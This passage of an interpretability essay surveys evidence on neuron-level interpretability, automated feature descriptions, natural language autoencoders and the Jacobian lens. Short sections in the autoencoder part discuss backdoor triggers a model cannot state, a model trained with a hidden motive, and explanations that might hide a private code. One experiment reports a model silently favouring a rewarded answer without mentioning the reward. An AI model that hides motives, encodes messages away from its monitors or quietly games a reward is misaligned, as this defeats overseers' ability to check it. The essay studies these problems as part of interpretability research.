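Cammarata thinks the last layer of InceptionV1 looked so incoherent because the network's architecture made the later layers overflow, and weak tools made the result look worse. He retrained the network with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training photographs the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons had been easy to interpret in the original network, but he puts the share at 99 to 100 per cent in the improved version.

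He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them legible at every size. The smaller ones have coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for cars where a large network has separate neurons for many kinds of car. In the most extreme test, described by Leiphone, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. This layer had contained the ten curve detectors, and information cannot bypass it. Each of the 10 new neurons was broader but still readable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced the ten curve detectors, and two neurons for circles covered what had been a more detailed set. If networks responded to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated things together, these 10 should have been unreadable mixtures.

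This is the best evidence in the essay, because it tests the network when neurons are scarce, which is the problem superposition is supposed to relieve. But it is unclear whether the finer distinctions are gone or are now represented by combinations of neurons. If later layers can still work out a curve's orientation from the joint activity of the ten neurons, those neurons represent more than ten features, even if each one is easy to interpret. If later layers can't, the network represents only coarser concepts. Training a classifier to read orientation from the ten activations, then interfering with whatever the classifier relies on, would distinguish the two cases.

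The results across sizes also resemble what Leask and colleagues found with dictionaries, where a larger one splits the entries of a smaller one. But a researcher chooses the size of a dictionary, while the number of neurons is a property of the network. So neurons could give each network a definite list of features without giving all networks the same list.

### Counting neurons with one job

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In such models a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as positive, and the two signs can have different meanings, so he counts each sign as a separate "pole".

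| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even by their most generous measure. In the same year, raters at Anthropic gave the median neuron of a small one-layer model 0 points out of 14, meaning that they had no idea what it did. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

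Cammarata is open about how much the percentages depend on thresholds. One is how weak an activation has to be before it stops counting. He mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Suppose that it activates at strength 10 on ten passages about the *Titanic*, at strength 4 on thirty passages about other voyages, and at strength 1 on sixty passages about steam engines. Then the share of its activity that concerns the *Titanic* depends on the rule:

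| What counts | Share for the *Titanic* |
|---|---|
| Activations above half the maximum | 100% |
| All activations, weighted by strength | 36% |
| All activations, counted equally | 10% |

Another threshold is how similar two things must be to count as one, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. The figures also vary with the depth of the layer, and tools make mistakes. One tool gave the *Titanic* neuron unrelated jobs because it examined only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to appear. Cammarata estimates that closer to 97 per cent of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures in the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, but the samples were small. He warns against treating any of these numbers as precise.

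Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore about 3.3 million poles, so the remaining 2 to 4 per cent is 65,000 to 130,000 poles that nobody yet understands.

### How other researchers responded

The essay attracted attention far beyond the field. MIT Technology Review reported on it in October 2026 and collected objections, which the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Potts, who had defended interpretability against sceptics a year earlier, said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed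 the big picture significantly. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be right, since "understand" can mean very different things. A person might know what each neuron responds to without being able to explain how thousands of them together produce an answer. Hilton's organisation sets a standard so demanding that a network with 432 weights is still a hard problem. Potts's complaint is weaker now than it was in October, because several groups have since published measurements.

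In November, Cammarata's Goodfire colleague Tigges and others reported a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a component called a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of the many groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's error at predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also sorted each neuron's activity by the circuits it took part in, instead of by whether the texts looked similar. Most neurons had a single role in these circuits, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

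The result on weak activations comes from one model, and the group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. They allowed the same 2.9 per cent increase in error and asked how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In all four families of ordinary models, the share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Google's Gemma 3, for example. But the number of neurons needed rises:

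| Model family | Weights, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The Goodfire measurement had also left one always-active expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the same model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens together. Inneratom-ai hasn't yet run that check on the model Goodfire used, and expects that the result may differ there.

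These figures weaken the claim that large models use few neurons at a time. They have little bearing on Cammarata's main claim, that each neuron makes sense, because 286,000 neurons could all make sense, although interpreting them would take a very long time.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides more direct evidence on that claim. Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the model's running vector as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both in a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated functions if judged by its inputs but only one if judged by its output. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

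This favours neurons as units, but the words "at once" make the standard easier to meet than Cammarata's, because a neuron could add different things on different occasions and still meet it. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so the combination can be interpreted, but no single neuron stands for the fact itself.

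### What would settle it

The group inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90 per cent figure. A random sample of 1,000 poles should be enough to determine the figure to within about two percentage points. Setting the criterion is harder, because the researchers would need to fix the cut-off for weak activations and define "one job" before looking at the data. The raters also shouldn't know where each set of examples came from.

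Some of the examples should come from random directions and from an untrained network. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ran such a comparison on BERT, people found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. Cammarata's 90 per cent would be impressive if raters found one main job for only 20 per cent of random directions, but it would be weak evidence about neurons if they found one for 85 per cent. The examples should also come from several kinds of text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that researchers studied these models in large part because they behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations, and a neuron that has one job in ordinary prose may have another in computer code or in an attacker's prompt.

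Labels alone can't settle the question of superposition, because it involves combinations of neurons. Someone would have to search a large model systematically for circuits like the one Cammarata withdrew, where later neurons recover a feature from a set of neurons that each stand for something else. A few confirmed cases would show that a list of neurons leaves out some features. If a thorough search found none, that would be good evidence for his view, and much better evidence than the current lack of published examples, which may only mean that few people have looked.

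Neurons and dictionaries could also be compared directly. An analyst would use the same number of words to describe either the neurons or the dictionary entries that are active on a passage, and an experimenter would test which description better predicts the effect of changing some of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, ran a practical version of this test. Neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

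A model might have one definite list of units in one part and several equally good lists in another. Olah argued that the activation rule inside a layer makes training more likely to produce individually meaningful neurons. No such rule applies to the running vector that connects a transformer's layers, so the individual numbers in it have no special status, and researchers looking for features there still have to find directions or larger structures such as the weekday circle.

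## Whether the content of a feature can be put into words

Researchers have to work out what each unit represents, whether the right units are neurons, directions or larger structures. A large model has millions of them, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers now use language models to write the descriptions. Researchers also need to check these descriptions. If a feature's content can be put into words, someone given only the description should be able to predict when the feature is active.

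### Scoring a description by its predictions

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, built an automatic version of this test at OpenAI. As Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* explains, it uses three language models:

1. The subject model contains the neuron. Researchers run it on passages of text and record the neuron's activation on each token.
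2. The explainer reads some of the passages along with the activations, and writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
3. The simulator reads only the description and the test passages, and guesses the activation on each token.

The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means they are no help.

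Suppose a neuron responds to the month of March, and the test passage is "In March the troops march".

| | In | March | the | troops | march | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Guess from "the word march" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.61 |
| Guess from "names of months" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"The word march" scores lower because it wrongly predicts activity on the verb. If the passage contained only the month, both descriptions would score 1. "Names of months" is also too broad for this neuron, but only a passage that mentioned another month would show this. A high score is therefore good evidence for a description only if the test passages include similar words that don't activate the neuron.

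*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's announcement of the work, reported that GPT-4 had described 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Most of the descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than those people wrote. According to Bau Lab, the average score in one layer was 0.147. A description with that score accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity, because the score is a correlation and its square gives the share accounted for.

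A low score can mean that the description is wrong, that the simulator misread a good description, or that the neuron has no short description. The low scores were at least partly due to the tools. Scores rose when OpenAI used a more capable explainer, or had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its descriptions accordingly.

The researchers also reached an average score of 0.718 in that layer by searching for directions with high-scoring descriptions, instead of using individual neurons. So a short text can describe some directions in the layer fairly well. But the search selected these directions for being easy to describe, and the experiments with probes showed that a network doesn't necessarily use a direction that people can interpret.

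*NeuronScope* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the rule of one description per neuron, which encourages vague generalisations when a neuron responds to several things. Its method sorts the texts that activate a neuron into groups and describes each group separately. This is reasonable for a polysemantic neuron, but extra descriptions will nearly always improve the fit, so the descriptions also have to predict the neuron's response to new texts.

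A description of what activates a feature can also miss what the feature does. Researchers could make little sense of the neuron in Llama that adds the name "John" until they looked at its output. Descriptions based on the words a feature promotes predict its effect on the output better than those based on the texts that activate it, and combining the two works best. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces five new ways to score automatically generated descriptions of sparse autoencoder entries.

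More recently, researchers have trained models specifically to explain features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a team from MIT and the research lab Transluce trained models to predict what activates their own features, what happens when an experimenter changes one of their activations, and which words in the input mattered to their decisions. Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them. This suggests that a model has some usable information about its own features that it could put into words. However, the correct answers used in training came from existing interpretability methods, so a model could also learn those methods' mistakes.

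### Replacing part of a model with descriptions

Cammarata's estimate that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in a current model have one main job suggests that descriptions have improved greatly since 2023. But finding a label that fits is much easier than writing a description that could replace the neuron. *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, from the research group EleutherAI, tested the harder standard on a transcoder, the kind of sparse replacement that attribution graphs use. A language model described each of the transcoder's features, and a simulator used the descriptions to predict how active each feature should be. The researchers then ran the original model with these predictions in place of the real activations. The model predicted text about as badly as it did when they set the output of the component that the transcoder replaces to zero.

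This failure doesn't show that the features are indescribable. When most features are inactive, even a low error rate can produce more false activations than correct ones. Suppose a transcoder has 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on a given token. A simulator that recognises 45 of the active ones and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the others as active will produce about 100 false activations, more than twice the number of correct ones. Each description may be accurate enough for a person to understand what the feature is about, but not nearly exact enough to compute with.

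### Translating an activation vector into text

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that describes a whole activation vector at once instead of one feature at a time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained autoencoders whose code is a passage of English. The method uses three copies of the same language model:

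1. Run the first copy, the target model, on a text and record its activation vector h at one token. In the main experiments, h comes from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Rescale h to length 1.
2. Give h to the second copy, the verbaliser, by putting it into a fixed prompt where the vector for a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes an explanation z, which is less than 500 tokens long.
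3. Give z, but not h or the original text, to the third copy, the reconstructor. It turns z back into a vector, AR(z).
4. Train the reconstructor to reduce the error, and train the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for explanations that lead to smaller errors.

The loss is the average squared distance between the original vector and the reconstructed one:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖².

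The researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation vector. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the vectors lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the loss is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation vector in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries by reading each text and imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The fraction was 0.3 to 0.4 after this warm start, and training on reconstruction raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

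The explanations can suggest hypotheses that researchers had not considered. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, "Russian" kept appearing in the explanations well before the answer, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples. A method that needed labelled examples of the right concept could have helped only if someone had already suspected which concept to look for.

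### What the explanations leave out

A fraction of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variation unexplained. This remainder is not good evidence of content that words can't express, or of xeno-representations, because the score was still rising, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. If, for example, it was 0.4 after 100 steps and 0.7 after 10,000, the same trend would take it to 0.85 after 100,000 steps and 1 after a million. The score can't exceed 1, so it must level off eventually, but it is not yet clear where.

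Even a score that did level off would have more ordinary explanations, such as the length limit. An activation vector contains thousands of numbers, too many to list in 500 tokens, even though each one can be put into words. A good description of a face likewise leaves out the exact distance between the eyes, although that distance can be stated. The score could also be limited by how well the verbaliser writes or how well the reconstructor reads.

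The fraction also weights information by how much it varies, regardless of how much it affects the model's output. A direction that accounts for 1 per cent of the variance may determine whether the model answers yes or no, yet an explanation could omit it and score almost as well. Conversely, much of the remaining 30 per cent could be detail that the model never uses. Researchers could test this by replacing the original vector with the reconstructed one and measuring which of the model's abilities get worse.

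Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". For example, a model trained to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears might be unable to state the trigger, even though other methods could detect it. That would be a serious gap for anyone checking the model's safety. But the person who planted the trigger could say what it was, so the concept would not be beyond human language.

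### Whether the words keep their ordinary meaning

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an explanation means what it appears to mean. Let c be any reversible code that turns one passage into another of the same length, such as swapping "rabbit" with "tax" throughout. If the verbaliser applies c to everything it writes and the reconstructor reverses c before reading, the reconstructed vectors are exactly the same:

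AR(c⁻¹(c(z))) = AR(z).

The loss therefore can't distinguish ordinary English from a private code. For the same reason, remixing the features of Grietzer's autoencoder left its copies unchanged. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations did turn into garbled text while the fraction of variance explained kept rising.

Besides using the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. To test whether the explanations contained a hidden code, they altered them without changing their meaning and gave the new versions to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing, shuffling the paragraphs and translating into French each lowered the score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. If the reconstructor had relied on a code in the exact wording or order, these changes would have lowered the score much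 more. Cutting an explanation to two or three sentences did lower the score substantially, but it also removed real information.

These tests are good evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words. They are weaker evidence that each statement is true, because a paraphrase preserves false statements as well as true ones. The explanations contain many false details. An explanation for the couplet about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Another explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention.

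A false detail can still help the reconstructor. Suppose a passage describes the Korean court without naming a king, and the explanation names one. The name is wrong, but it gives the reconstructor the country, period and subject in a single word. Training rewards the verbaliser for being informative in this way, and only indirectly for being truthful. The researchers' measurements fit this account. Deleting true statements from an explanation harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false statements related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones.

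False statements about the text remained about equally common throughout training, even as the score improved. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than those about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the explanations for themes and check important findings by other means. That is sensible, but their reliability figures cover only claims that can be compared with the text, and a claim that the model suspects or is planning something cannot be checked that way.

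### Editing an explanation

An experimenter can test such a claim by changing the words and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit repeatedly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation at that point.

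When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were clumsy. When the researchers replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding the difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The plan may have been stored partly at other tokens or layers, or the reconstruction may have been too rough.

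Another experiment better answers the objection that the edit merely made the word "mouse" more likely. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the explanations to say that even numbers were penalised. The resulting change made odd answers much more common than an equally large change in a random direction did. The words they added included neither "odd" nor any particular number, so the best explanation is that "penalty" had something like its ordinary meaning for the reconstructor. However, the effect was fragile, because small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour even without any intervention.

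Some of the content might also come from the verbaliser rather than the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a model deliberately trained to have a hidden motive. Automated investigators with access to the explanations discovered the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent when they had other tools instead. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the same model, so it could have mentioned the motive because of its own training, even if the activation contained only a faint hint. Giving the same verbaliser activations from a model without the motive would help separate the two sources. If it still mentioned the motive, its explanations would be poor evidence of what the activation contained.

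### Words that a model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens avoids the need for a second model that writes freely. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to find activity that is in a position to influence what a model will say later. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final layer's vector changes when an experimenter slightly changes each number in an earlier layer's vector. For layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

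J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

over a thousand prompts, over positions t in the text, and over each position t′ from t onwards. Multiplying an activation vector by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step, which turns a vector into a score for each token, gives a ranked list of words.

The averaging separates what a pattern of activity generally disposes the model to say from what it causes in one text. Suppose one pattern raises the score for "spider" by 0.2 in every context, while another raises it by 2 in one context out of a hundred and has no effect in the rest. Their averages are 0.2 and 0.02, so the lens associates the first pattern with "spider" much more strongly. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) examines why such an average can work well and how the model's non-linear steps distort it.

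The lens can reveal words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the calculation. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). This is strong evidence that the model used the pattern as an intermediate step, because changing a passive record would not have changed the answer.

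Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space component of an activation vector as the part that a few of these patterns can reproduce. In the layers where the lens works well, about 25 patterns are typically active at once, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance. They nevertheless have a large effect on what the model can report, so variance is a bad measure of their importance. The researchers asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, then tried to replace its choice with another. Swapping only the J-space component put the new choice among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, which contains about 93 per cent of the variance, did so in only 5 per cent.

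### What lies outside the J-space

The 90 per cent figure depends partly on a rule that allows only a few patterns at a time, so it doesn't show that 90 per cent of the model's activity can't be put into words. Without the rule, the patterns might be able to reproduce the entire vector, because there are more patterns than dimensions.

Much of what lies outside the J-space is also easy for people to name. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so the information that the passage was in Spanish must also have been available outside the J-space. Similarly, Claude could continue a story in the past tense without "past" appearing in the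 lens, but the word did appear when Claude was asked when the events took place.

The lens thus separates what a model is ready to talk about from what it uses automatically. This is different from separating what people can understand from what they can't. "Spanish" and "past tense" are ordinary concepts, and most of the sparse-autoencoder features outside the J-space concern syntax and similar bookkeeping. People likewise use rules of grammar that they can't state, though linguists often can.

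The lens would be a poor tool for finding a xeno-representation, whether inside or outside the J-space, because it always returns words from a fixed vocabulary. The basic method gives one pattern per token, so even "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) works on extending the method to longer expressions. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" also doesn't show how the items are related. The lists from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues can't make sense of some lists from later layers either, and say they don't know whether those contain noise, concepts with no single-token name, or something real that they are failing to recognise.

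The unreadable lists would be a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts. Researchers could collect the lists that recur across many texts, change the activity behind them, and see whether the effects are specific. If they are, the researchers will have identified a feature without interpreting it, and will need some way other than reading a description to learn what it represents.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

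People learn many concepts from examples before they can define them, so a feature without a name might still be teachable. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. Their paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, describes a procedure that begins inside the network and ends with human players:

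1. Compare the lines of play that AlphaZero prefers with worse ones that it considered, and find a direction in its activations that separates them. This direction is a candidate concept.
2. Collect positions in which the concept is especially strong, and train a weaker version of AlphaZero on them. Keep the concept only if the weaker version then chooses the stronger one's moves more often in new positions.
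3. Discard concepts that human games can account for as well as AlphaZero's own games can.
4. Give chess grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining concepts, show them AlphaZero's solutions, and then test them on new puzzles that use the same concepts.

Four leading grandmasters took part, and all four did better on the new puzzles after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. No one had to explain the concept in words. Been Kim, one of the researchers, draws on an idea from education called the zone of proximal development, which covers what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) adds that the players' comments suggested some explicit understanding of the ideas behind the moves, though it was hard to judge how complete.

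The study is the most direct evidence so far that people can learn something from a network's internal features that was not already common knowledge among experts. It counts against the view that people can never understand what lies outside their existing concepts. It can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the second step removed any that were hard to teach to another network. Those are probably the concepts people are least likely to be able to learn.

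The study had only four players, and it also leaves some doubt about what they learned. The puzzles came from positions in which AlphaZero plays unlike a human, so a grandmaster who had seen several solutions might just have started looking for surprising moves. An experiment could check this by teaching half the players one concept and half another, then testing everyone on both. Each group should improve more on the concept it was taught if the players learned the concepts themselves, and about equally on both if they learned only to expect surprising moves.

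Someone who passed such a test would judge new cases as the network does, and so would meet the standard suggested earlier for having a concept, but they would not necessarily have words for it. Hall and Vold think this kind of learning matters more than the machine's results. In *AI can uncover humanity's unknown unknowns*, they argue that people should treat systems such as AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as teachers, and study how AlphaGo won at Go instead of only lamenting the defeat.

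### Coining new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for inventing words for concepts that people can learn but have no word for. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and treat interpretability as a problem of communication. If a machine's concept is described with an existing word, people will tend to interpret it as the nearest human concept, whereas a new word can have its own meaning. They want words that are general enough to be useful in many situations but precise enough to convey something definite.

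To show that a model can learn such a word, they add it to the model's vocabulary and train only the vector that represents it. One word lets a user control the length of a response, and another makes responses more varied. Both words work as instructions, so the model has learned to connect each one with something it can do.

However, length and variety are concepts that people already had. The two examples show that people can give a machine a word for something they want, which is easier than giving people a word for something only the machine distinguishes. Naming a feature also doesn't explain it. The physicists in Boge's example could have named each of SciNet's neurons without knowing that one of them tracked damping. The name would have helped them discuss the neuron and compare their guesses, but they would still have had to find out what it measured.

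People who use a new word for a feature also need to agree about what it applies to, and their use of it must match the feature. Suppose two people learn the word from examples, and each then matches the feature on 80 per cent of new inputs. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree with each other 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree 95 per cent of the time, they have almost certainly learned the same rule, but it differs from the network's. Their word would be usable, but it would describe a new human concept rather than the feature. A study of coined words should therefore report both how often people agree with each other and how often they match the feature.

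### From chess to science

The journalist Grace Huckins doubts that the success with chess will carry over easily to science. Her article "AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?" appeared in MIT Technology Review in November 2026, as an excerpt from a book on AI and science. According to Newsroom America's summary, two of the article's reasons are that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles and that scientists are unlikely to be satisfied with a method they can't fully explain to their colleagues.

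Chess is unusually well suited to this kind of teaching. A position fits on one board, the rules are known, and a program can work out the consequences of a move within seconds. Some scientific problems could be made into similar puzzles. A student could predict the result of an experiment, see the network's prediction and the real result, and then try another. This would be practical for a pendulum, where each trial takes seconds, but much less so for a drug whose effects take years to appear. In chess the rules decide who wins, but scientific puzzles would also require a network that is right about the world.

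The objection about explanation is harder to answer. A grandmaster who plays better has what they wanted, even if they can't say why the moves work. A physicist who could predict results by intuition would have something useful, but other physicists could not check the reasoning or combine it with the rest of their theories. Skill may still help people find an explanation, since someone who can reliably recognise a pattern can more easily work out what its instances have in common.

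Newsroom America also reports that Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI in physics, expects computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", but thinks other tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. That would help if the solutions are hard to understand mainly because they are long. A person can check a proof with ten thousand simple steps one step at a time, but may still not see why the theorem is true. If a single step depends on a concept that nobody has, dividing the solution further won't supply it, and physicists would have to learn that concept from examples, as the grandmasters did.
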